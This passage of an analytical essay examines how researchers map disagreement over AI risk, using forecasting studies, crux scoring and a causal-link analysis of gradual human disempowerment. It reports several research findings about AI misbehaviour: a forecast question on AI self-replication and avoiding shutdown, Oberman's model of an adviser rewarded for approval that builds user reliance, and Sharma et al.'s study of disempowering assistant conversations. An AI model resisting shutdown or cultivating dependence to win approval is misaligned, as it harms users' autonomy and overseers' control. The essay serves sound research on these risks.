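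This is good evidence that the models can break down a summary, but language models also wrote the summaries. The students had also reviewed an earlier version of the output for the same 30 summaries and been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 lines of reasoning. A fresh sample would have been a harder test of the improved version.

Koçak and colleagues report no comparable human check of the later steps, in which the models identified whether two claims conflict and classified the type of dispute, but they do report how often the models agreed. On existential risk, the first two models both found the conflict in 74 per cent of cases. When their findings matched, they gave the dispute the same type 85 per cent of the time. This agreement is fairly high, but it doesn't show that the classifications are correct, because two models can make the same mistake.

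The study also compares two different sets of labels. The baseline uses the labels of the premises, while the observed shares use labels that the models gave to the disputes in a separate step. For example, LeCun compares AI safety to the gradual improvement of jet engines, and Yampolskiy compares it to a perpetual motion machine. The models labelled the premises behind these analogies as factual or definitional, but labelled the dispute between them as causal. This relabelling would push the share of causal disputes above the baseline even if speakers contested causal premises no more than others. The researchers could measure the effect by counting the labels of the premises on each side of every dispute.

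Unstated premises are a larger problem. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises and 32.3 per cent of the causal ones implicit, so the models inferred them by assuming that each speaker meant to argue coherently. Koçak and colleagues cite this step in reply to the objection that a study of transcripts will miss unspoken values. The reply is only partly convincing, because a model may well supply a value that almost everyone accepts, which would make the two sides look more alike than they are. Koçak and colleagues write that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, which is very plausible, but neither man's listed premises include a value.

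The guests also all appeared on one podcast, whose host chose them and asked the questions. Politicians, trade unionists or the general public might disagree about other things. Guests may give different reasons in public from the ones that persuaded them, as Axelrod's politicians may have done in minuted meetings.

### Bringing the two sides together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025.

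The 22 participants formed two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters" (generalists with an excellent forecasting record) and two domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, they read background material, debated online and met in pairs for video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

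They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecasts hardly converged:

| Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate didn't cause all of the small change in the concerned group's forecasts. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of those six cited the growing response of policymakers and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap between the groups, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants had proposed many possible cruxes, which the researchers turned into forecasting questions, mostly about events before 2030.

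### Value of information and value of discrimination

Rosenberg and colleagues scored these questions in two ways. Let U be the outcome in dispute and C the event that a question asks about. The value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects the answer to change their forecast of U:

VOI = P(C) × K[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × K[P(U if not C), P(U)]

K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

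K measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q, and is 0 if they are equal. The logarithms are to base 10. The most valuable possible question would reveal U itself, so researchers can express any VOI as a percentage of that question's VOI.

The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much closer two people's forecasts would be, on average, once they knew the answer. In percentage points, it is:

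VOD = gap now − [P(C) × gap if C + P(not C) × gap if not C]

Rosenberg and colleagues rank questions with a logarithmic version, based on how much each person's forecasting score would improve if they adopted the other's view and the other were right. The simpler version is enough to show the idea.

Suppose Experts 1 and 2 forecast whether people will have lost most of their influence over society by 2100. The question is whether the share of adults in paid work will fall by a fifth before 2035 in the countries that use AI most. All the numbers are invented:

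| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that employment falls this far | 50% | 10% | |
| Forecast of lost influence if it does | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Forecast of lost influence if it doesn't | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Forecast now | 40% | 10% | 30 |

The VOI is 0.037 for Expert 1 and 0.034 for Expert 2, or 13 and 24 per cent of their maximums. The VOD depends on whose probability of C the researcher uses. With Expert 1's 50 per cent, the expected gap is 10 points and the VOD is 20 points. With Expert 2's 10 per cent, the expected gap is 14 points and the VOD is 16 points. Either way, learning the answer to the question would close more than half of the gap on average.

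The question works so well because the experts roughly agree about what a fall in employment would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. If they thought it equally likely, the VOD could not be positive. Each expert's forecasts after learning the answer must average out to their present forecast, so the average difference between the two experts would still be 30 points. A good question for narrowing a dispute is therefore one whose answer the two sides predict differently.

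A question has a value of information (VOI) of 0 for someone whose forecast would be the same whatever the answer. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a participant put the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people before 2030.

### What the short-term cruxes were worth

Here are some of the questions and each group's median answers. The researchers calculated each median separately, so a row doesn't describe any one participant.

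| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk forecast if yes / no | Sceptics' risk forecast if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
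| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The question about evaluators was one of the best for narrowing the dispute. Its answer would be expected to reduce the median pair of opponents' gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent. Unlike with the employment question in the invented example, most of the disagreement would remain whatever the answer.

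One reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will later raise that forecast to 1 per cent, so no question can be expected to move the sceptics far. Much could also happen later in the century that nobody could observe by 2030. The participants answered only one question at a time, so the results don't show how far several surprising answers together would move them.

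For each group, the most informative short-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be sensible, since respected colleagues who change their minds have probably seen new evidence. But the answer wouldn't show what that evidence was, and a causal map has no arrow for a belief that rests on trust in other people.

Most of the questions run until 2030, so the participants' short-term forecasts can't be fully scored yet. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the question about that has very probably resolved positively in substance, whatever its exact criteria. The answer should make little difference to the dispute, because it was worth 0.29 per cent of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic.

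### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested another way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each to name events that would greatly change their estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviewees arranged these events in a tree, where each branch shows how much more or less likely a later event becomes if an earlier one happens.

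The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, and eight forecasters estimated how the answers would change their view. The researchers then compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

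The result supports interviewing people before writing a list of questions, as a researcher would before making a fixed-list map. The study was small, though, and some of the forecasts were snap judgements made in a minute or less. The comparison also somewhat favoured the interview-based questions, because the platforms hadn't chosen theirs to be informative about extinction.

The branches of a conditional tree need not be causal, even though the tree resembles a causal map. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately allowed any event that was informative about a later one. For example, a tree about storms could include a falling barometer reading, which helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it.

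### Cruxes and crucial links

A forecasting crux is a future observation that would make people's conclusions converge, unlike a crucial link, which is a present belief that keeps them from agreeing.

In the adversarial collaboration, one concerned participant said they would lower their forecast of catastrophe to perhaps 25 per cent if the economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a year and humanity survived that year. Growth that fast would suggest that very powerful AI already existed and hadn't killed everyone. The participant didn't mean that growth makes AI safer, so a causal arrow from growth to safety would misrepresent their beliefs.

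The two methods also leave out different things. The crucial-link calculation picks out S→N for the three invented experts, but it doesn't show what could bring them to agree. Learning the answer to the employment question might, but the forecasts don't show which belief it would change. Expert 1 might fear that a fall in employment would weaken citizens' leverage over government, or that it would lead to unrest.

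It would make sense to use the maps first to find the crucial link, then look for an observation that the experts predict differently because they disagree about that link. The employment question is a reasonable candidate for S→N. If employment falls sharply, Expert 2 has to explain why states and firms still need people as much as before. But a fall would be weaker evidence against someone who thinks governments need obedient citizens more than workers, so before writing the question, the researcher should ask why Expert 2 gave the link a zero.

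### Why the same evidence leads to different conclusions

Even a well-chosen observation may not settle a dispute. Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, distinguishes two reasons why people who have seen the same evidence disagree. They may have different models of how the world works, or they may share a model but use it differently. Takahashi lists four settings that can vary between people with the same model:

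- which evidence they give most weight to
- how many alternative explanations they keep in mind
- how much new information it takes to change their view
- how far into the future they look

Two people who both accept Expert 1's map, and so have a distance of 0 between their maps, could still frame the problem very differently. One might rely on employment statistics, look at the next five years and see no cause for alarm. The other might also give weight to a vague sense that public institutions are fragile, keep the worst case in mind, look at the next fifty years and want immediate regulation.

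The settings can change the model over time, because they affect what people read and notice. In Takahashi's example, someone who has mainly studied successful inventions learns that early adoption leads to trial and error, which leads to improvement, while someone who has mainly studied accidents learns that a lack of regulation lets accidents accumulate until the public loses trust. A new report of an AI failure then confirms what each already believed.

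This suggests a test in which the researcher asks both people to consider the same evidence over the same period. If their conclusions then match, the disagreement was about the settings. If they still differ, the researcher looks for an observation or experiment for which their models predict different results. Takahashi offers a theory and a stylised example about AI regulation but no data, so nobody knows how often the test would separate the two cases.

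The adversarial collaboration suggests that the two groups weighted types of evidence differently. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this means. One suggested that the difference may come from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, whereas a sceptic can point to precedent. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records should count against it. Checking whether the same people differ in this way on other subjects would help settle this, and the Institute lists it as a question for future research.

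### Gradual disempowerment in these studies

Both the podcast study and the adversarial collaboration found more disagreement about causes and forecasts than about values. Koçak and colleagues treat the collaboration as independent support for their result, but this support is limited because the collaboration had little chance of finding a dispute about values. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of a defined catastrophe and looked for events that would change their estimates. How bad someone thinks extinction would be shouldn't affect how likely they think it is.

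The outcomes in these studies also differed from gradual disempowerment. A world of healthy, prosperous people with no say over their future would not count as an existential catastrophe in the collaboration, or as extinction in the conditional-trees study, where extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. One of that study's most informative questions concerned "administrative disempowerment", such as AI systems keeping at least 5 per cent of adults from voting in a national election. But the forecasters rated the question by how informative it was about extinction. It also describes a conspicuous event, and a gradual loss of influence might never include one.

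Rosenberg and colleagues came closest to asking about gradual disempowerment when they asked in which year, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics therefore seem to expect centuries to pass between AI becoming better than people at most intellectual work and people losing control of events. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many tasks would still require people, which is close to Expert 2's reason for rejecting S→N. The Institute hasn't fully explained the delay, and a causal map would be a good way to investigate it.

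Values might matter more in disagreements about gradual disempowerment than in those about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some participants might not consider it bad for AI to become the main force in the world. People could also disagree about what it means for humans to steer society when they take most of their advice from AI systems. That would make the debate more like the one about relationships, where values and definitions together account for about 40 per cent of the roots of disagreement.

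The podcast study recorded some arguments of this kind. Two speakers argued that AI would take over decisions until people lost their agency. Another argued that average workers would be abandoned if the economy had little use for them, which would push society towards revolution or authoritarian rule. Koçak and colleagues catalogued 143 such mechanisms across their three topics, each as a sequence of causal steps. These would be useful for compiling a fixed list, but they aren't complete maps. The steps have no weights, and the guests didn't all answer the same questions, so a guest who never mentioned a mechanism hasn't necessarily rejected it.

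## The causal links in dispute in accounts of gradual disempowerment

The invented experts' two main disputes, over whether AI makes people less needed and whether its advice helps citizens, also occur in the published debate, along with several others. None of the writers below drew a signed map, so the links and signs here are an interpretation of their prose, and another reader might code some of them differently. Coding can vary a lot. When Panda and colleagues had two language models map the newspaper essay by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, Gemini's maps had 12 or 15 concepts depending on its instructions, and GPT-4.1's had 24 or 20. A writer who doesn't mention a link hasn't denied it, so this section leaves unmentioned links blank instead of coding them as zero.

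### The chain in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues follow the loss of influence through the economy, the state and culture. Their argument comes to roughly these eleven links:

| Where | Link | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI does more of society's work → people earn money from work | − | Firms that keep people lose business to cheaper rivals |
| Economy | People earn money from work → the economy produces what people want | + | Firms make things for whoever can pay |
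| State | AI does more of society's work → states and firms need people | − | AI replaces workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers |
| State | States and firms need people → governments heed citizens | + | A state that neglects the people it depends on weakens itself |
| State | AI does more of society's work → governments heed citizens | − | Officials use AI to choose, write and interpret laws, and people lose track of how the state works |
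| Culture | AI does more of society's work → culture serves people | − | AI makes more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses |
| Culture | States and firms need people → culture serves people | + | Ideas that stopped people from working used to die out |
| Between | AI does more of society's work → companies influence policy | + | Companies spend the profits from replacing people on lobbying |
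| Between | Companies influence policy → governments heed citizens | − | Policy follows the companies' interests instead |
| Between | Governments heed citizens → AI does more of society's work | − | Citizens can demand limits on AI |
| Between | Culture serves people → AI does more of society's work | − | People who value human control hand over less of it |

The second link about culture is probably the least familiar. Groups used to depend on their members' labour, so a group whose beliefs made its members idle, or killed them, lost out to other groups. If AI keeps the economy running regardless, such beliefs can spread without putting the group at a disadvantage.

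The last two links in the table lead back to the start, creating five feedback loops. Three pass through the government: one directly, one through the need for people and one through company lobbying. The other two pass through culture, one directly and one through the need for people. Each loop has two minus signs, so all five are reinforcing. This is why Kulveit and colleagues don't expect one system to rescue the others. People who lose out in the market can normally vote for a government that will regulate it, but that only works while the government still responds to them.

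### Other routes to a similar end

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) also describes a slow build-up of harms, which Petr Jedlička summarises in *Why do we need social singularity?*. These harms make one another worse and together wear down society's resilience until it collapses: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, companies and governments may keep running very efficiently but no longer for people's benefit. A map that ended in one concept called "catastrophe" would hide this difference.

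Sahoo describes a route to disempowerment that begins with AI systems that select information to hold attention. These systems make visible crises seem more urgent than slow structural problems. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. Officials then lose expertise, which makes further delegation look sensible and leaves nobody able to challenge it. Because this loop doesn't depend on people becoming less needed, it could run in a country where everyone still works and pays taxes, and Expert 2, who rejects S→N, could still find it convincing.

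Sahoo also reports a simulation in which human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. The usual safeguards, such as formal ways to contest an AI system's decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. The simulation shows what follows from Sahoo's assumptions, one of which is that a point of no return exists. It isn't evidence about how fast any real government would lose its expertise.

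### Owners without wages

Tom Davidson gives the best-developed sceptical reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that people will stop earning wages but not that they will lose control of the economy, because some will still own capital and can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition may push those wages down to subsistence, since AI workers are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever is left.

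Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. Davidson estimates that a world in which every human loses power, even though developers have solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on the online version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues made a similar objection, asking for a concrete story of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why, if people were starving while the economy served AI systems, no politician would win by promising to stop it.

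These objections add a path to the map. As AI does more of the work, owners' incomes rise, and the economy produces more of what owners want. For people without capital, income still falls, as on the original path. The two sides could accept all of each other's links and still disagree about whether people will steer society, because "people" can mean everyone or only some people. Another commenter gave a probability of about 40 per cent for gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power with a loss of democracy. Because this figure combines the two outcomes, readers can't tell from it which one the commenter thinks more likely.

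Experts also dispute whether ownership brings control. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that future owners could be like monarchs who own everything in name but have little freedom to act. Duvenaud thinks it's unclear whether people who produce nothing and decide nothing would keep their property in a vast machine economy, though keeping them alive might be cheap. The comparison with monarchs is weakened by the fact that English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a deposition, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual one.

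A better comparison may be with ordinary shareholders, who seldom know what their companies are doing but still receive the profits. This arrangement would last only if courts and governments kept enforcing the shareholders' claims. Davidson's argument about the economy therefore relies on the state continuing to serve at least the owners.

### Why governments heed citizens

Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that states will have less reason to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value. Both therefore accept the link N→V, although they expect it to lead to different outcomes.

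The usual evidence for this link comes from rentier states, whose revenue comes mainly from oil or another resource instead of their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services while giving citizens little say in government. These two countries are reasonable evidence that a state can ignore its citizens' political wishes when it doesn't need their taxes, but poor evidence that it will let them go hungry.

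Norway has a large oil income and a government that answers to voters. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so perhaps a state's need for its citizens matters more for creating responsive institutions than for keeping them. If so, AI would be less of a threat to established democracies than the comparison with oil states suggests. But Norway still taxes and employs its citizens, and a state that ran on AI might do neither.

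Taxing AI could affect citizens in two opposite ways. The revenue could replace lost wages, as Davidson suggests, but it would also free the state from depending on taxes on work. *Position* recommends passing such a tax early, before governments lose their reason to help citizens, but also predicts that governments living off AI taxes will lose that reason. Two experts could therefore agree that both effects exist and still disagree about the policy because they differ on which effect is stronger. A researcher should ask about income and political leverage separately.

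### Does AI advice strengthen citizens?

Even a single paper can support both signs for A→V. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours using AI to help citizens deliberate, but warns that people who let it form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. It also cites evidence that conversations with AI can change voters' preferences on contested issues. It recommends safeguards such as offering several options instead of one recommendation, and giving AI help only when people ask for it. The sign would then depend on how designers build the system. Davidson is more optimistic and thinks many problems of oversight would shrink if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests.

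Oberman has modelled how advice could weaken people. In the model by Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, an AI system can only give advice, and the person follows it some fraction of the time. This fraction, ε, changes after every message:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.10 for η and 0.05 for δ, someone who starts out ignoring the advice follows it 10 per cent of the time after one message and 54 per cent after ten, and eventually levels off at 67 per cent.

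An adviser that earns a reward whenever the person approves has an incentive to build this reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy includes building reliance when sessions last 16 rounds, but not when they last 15. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and a fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose, but neither measure restores control the person has already lost.

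The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. Oberman gives the example of a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead, then picks a different route. AI advice might help citizens in the same way, so the model can explain a negative A→V link but can't show whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Claude models classified the conversations, and over 95 per cent of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote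 the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action they regretted or that wasn't their own | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
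| The same, in conversations about society and culture | about 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

These rates are per conversation, so they understate how many people the problem affects. Someone who had three conversations a day would have an average of 0.8 severe ones a year, though the severe cases are probably concentrated among a few vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues also think they missed cases, since a user who regrets taking advice may never go back and say so.

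The figure for society and culture is the most relevant to A→V, because that category includes politics. But Sharma and colleagues didn't count conversations that left users better informed, and nobody measured whether the users became better or worse at pressing their government. The study shows that the harmful path exists and that its severe form is rare. That is compatible with Expert 1's weak plus, and with Expert 3's strong minus if milder effects add up over years.

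In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different users began leaving ratings. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, which resembles the reward for approval in Oberman's model. A company that trained its models on such ratings could create a reinforcing loop. But when the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers changed little.

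### What might slow the process

Jedlička objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have often fought over new technologies. Opposition could begin before AI has done much, because people act on what they expect, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it. Jedlička calls a sudden upheaval of this kind a social singularity.

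This adds two links to the map. As AI does more of society's work, more people organise against it (+), and their opposition slows its spread (−). The loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing. Kulveit and colleagues don't seem to rule this loop out, since voters in their account can also demand limits on AI until they lose the power to do so. They may think the loop is too weak.

Jedlička's historical examples suggest that conflict can speed up technology as well as slow it down. The success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, led the United States to spend much more on military science. Rivalry with China could speed up AI in the same way, while strikes and protests at home could slow it down. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario could also slow AI, since a collapsing society would presumably struggle to build and power data centres. A single link from "social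 breakdown" to AI progress would mix all three effects, so a researcher should ask about international rivalry, domestic opposition and economic collapse separately.

The effect of domestic opposition may also depend on whether anyone still needs the people who oppose AI. A strike puts pressure on an employer because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, the same strike achieves little, and the balancing loop fails when people most want it to work. An ordinary causal map can't show this because each link has a fixed weight. The researcher would have to ask experts to rate the link twice, once for a society that still needs most people's work and once for a society that doesn't.

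Davidson gives another reason to think people would slow their disempowerment. If they lose influence gradually, they have time to notice and respond, and they will have powerful AI to help them. The leaders of the countries and AI companies involved could also agree to stop a ruinous competition, since there are few of them and they would deal with one another repeatedly.

In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's co-authors was less sure and said their crux was whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. They imagined several local powers in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or each might rush to make a binding threat before the others could. More capable AI creates a balancing loop if smarter negotiators make agreement easier, and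 a reinforcing loop if they make it harder.

### The disputed links together

The table lists the main disputes. A plus or minus after a link shows the sign the people in the second column give it. A blank in the third column means none of the writers discussed here rejects the link.

| Link | Who asserts it | Who denies, reverses or doubts it | Kind of dispute | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
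| AI does more of society's work → states and firms need people (−) | Kulveit and colleagues, *Position* | Some sceptical forecasters, who expect many tasks to go on needing people | Existence and timing | Employment and wages in jobs where AI already outperforms people |
| States and firms need people → governments heed citizens (+) | Kulveit and colleagues, *Position*, Davidson | | Strength | What happened to political rights after states began to live off oil or other resources |
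| People own the capital → people control the economy (+) | Davidson | Duvenaud, interviewed by Wiblin | Strength, and who counts as "people" | Whether owners can overrule AI-run firms when their interests conflict |
| People rely on AI advice → citizens can press their government (+) | Davidson, if AI is aligned; *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, with safeguards | Oberman, for people who simply comply | Sign, and what counts as influence | Trials that give some citizens AI advice, then test them later without it |
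| People organise against AI → AI does more of society's work (−) | Jedlička | Sahoo, who expects safeguards only to delay the loss | Strength | Whether strikes, protests and laws have slowed the use of AI, and in which jobs |
| AI becomes more capable → rivals can reach agreements (+) | Davidson | A co-author of the original paper, who is unsure | Sign | Experiments in which people negotiate through increasingly capable AI systems |
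| Social breakdown → AI progress (−) | Jedlička, for some kinds of conflict | Jedlička's own military examples, which suggest a plus | Sign, and wording | AI investment and use during wars, unrest and economic crises |

Whether AI ends the need for people affects more of the map than any other question in the table. In Kulveit and colleagues' chain, it affects the state and culture and determines whether people go on earning wages, so a convincing answer would change several paths at once. The answer would matter less to someone persuaded by Sahoo or Oberman, whose paths don't include that need.

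Whether governments would restrain AI on their citizens' behalf is nearly as important, because three of the five loops include that link. The writers discussed here hardly debate it, so a search for disputes could easily miss it. These counts depend on how finely someone divides the argument into links, so small differences between them mean little.

Three of the disputed links, those concerning opposition to AI, AI advice and agreements between rivals, could each turn a reinforcing loop into a balancing one. Evidence about any of them would bear on whether a loss of influence keeps growing, rather than on how large the first loss will be. Someone who expects a large initial loss might still be optimistic about the next century if they trust these links to limit further losses.

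Evidence about causes would not settle some other disputes, because they are about what "influence" means. These include whether a world ruled by a few hundred owners counts as human disempowerment, and whether people lose influence when they hand over decisions to AI systems that serve them well. Davidson thinks handing over decisions this way could increase people's effective control, but someone who values taking part in decisions would call it a loss even if every decision were good.

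The two studies of advice also define losing power differently. Sharma and colleagues look at whether a person's beliefs are accurate and their actions fit their values, so someone who always follows good advice may lose nothing. Oberman measures a person's power by what they can secure regardless of what the adviser tells them to do, so the same person has lost power even if the adviser never misuses its influence. For the same citizen, the link A→V could therefore be positive under the first definition and negative under the second.

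### A study that would compare experts' maps

Nobody seems to have collected causal maps of gradual disempowerment from a panel of experts and compared them. The forum debates can't substitute for such a comparison, because their authors chose what to write about and mostly belong to one community. Economists and political scientists might dispute different links.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a large panel study on a fairly similar subject. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and could revise their answers after seeing other people's. They judged that the centralisation of power had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic effects within five years, even with practical countermeasures, and judged the same of inequality and unemployment. But they rated outcomes rather than causal links, and Saeri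 and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same outcome. Five years is also a short period for studying gradual disempowerment, which might take decades.

A study of the causal dispute could be much smaller, with perhaps 40 people: economists, political scientists, historians, AI researchers and forecasters, about half of them sceptical. It might run like this:

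1. Interview each expert alone and let them draw whatever links they like, before they see anyone else's map.
2. Combine these links with the ones in the published debate to make a fixed list of about 30. Define every concept in a sentence, and split broad ones such as "social breakdown".
3. Have everyone rate the whole list for sign and strength. "No effect" and "I don't know" must be separate answers, and experts should be able to add links, which all the others then rate too.
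4. Repeat the ratings about three weeks later, before any discussion, to find out how much they change anyway.
5. Publish a table of every link with the individual ratings, the number of blanks, the variance and the share of pairs with opposite signs.

At half a minute per link, the list would take each expert about 15 minutes, so asking for everything twice is affordable.

The list should also include more than one outcome. Experts could rate the effects on most people's influence, on the influence of the most powerful few, and on how well decisions serve people's interests. If two experts differ about only one of these, their dispute may be about what counts as disempowerment. The researchers should ask each expert how probable each outcome is and how much of society's work they expect AI to be doing by a given date, since a map records neither.

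After that, the researchers could look for the crucial links, repeating the calculation with different rules for combining paths, different ways of coding the ratings and different panel members. Because many of the proposed mechanisms are loops, they should also simulate the full maps. A link that ranks near the top in most versions of the calculation would be a good subject for a debate between the experts or for new research.
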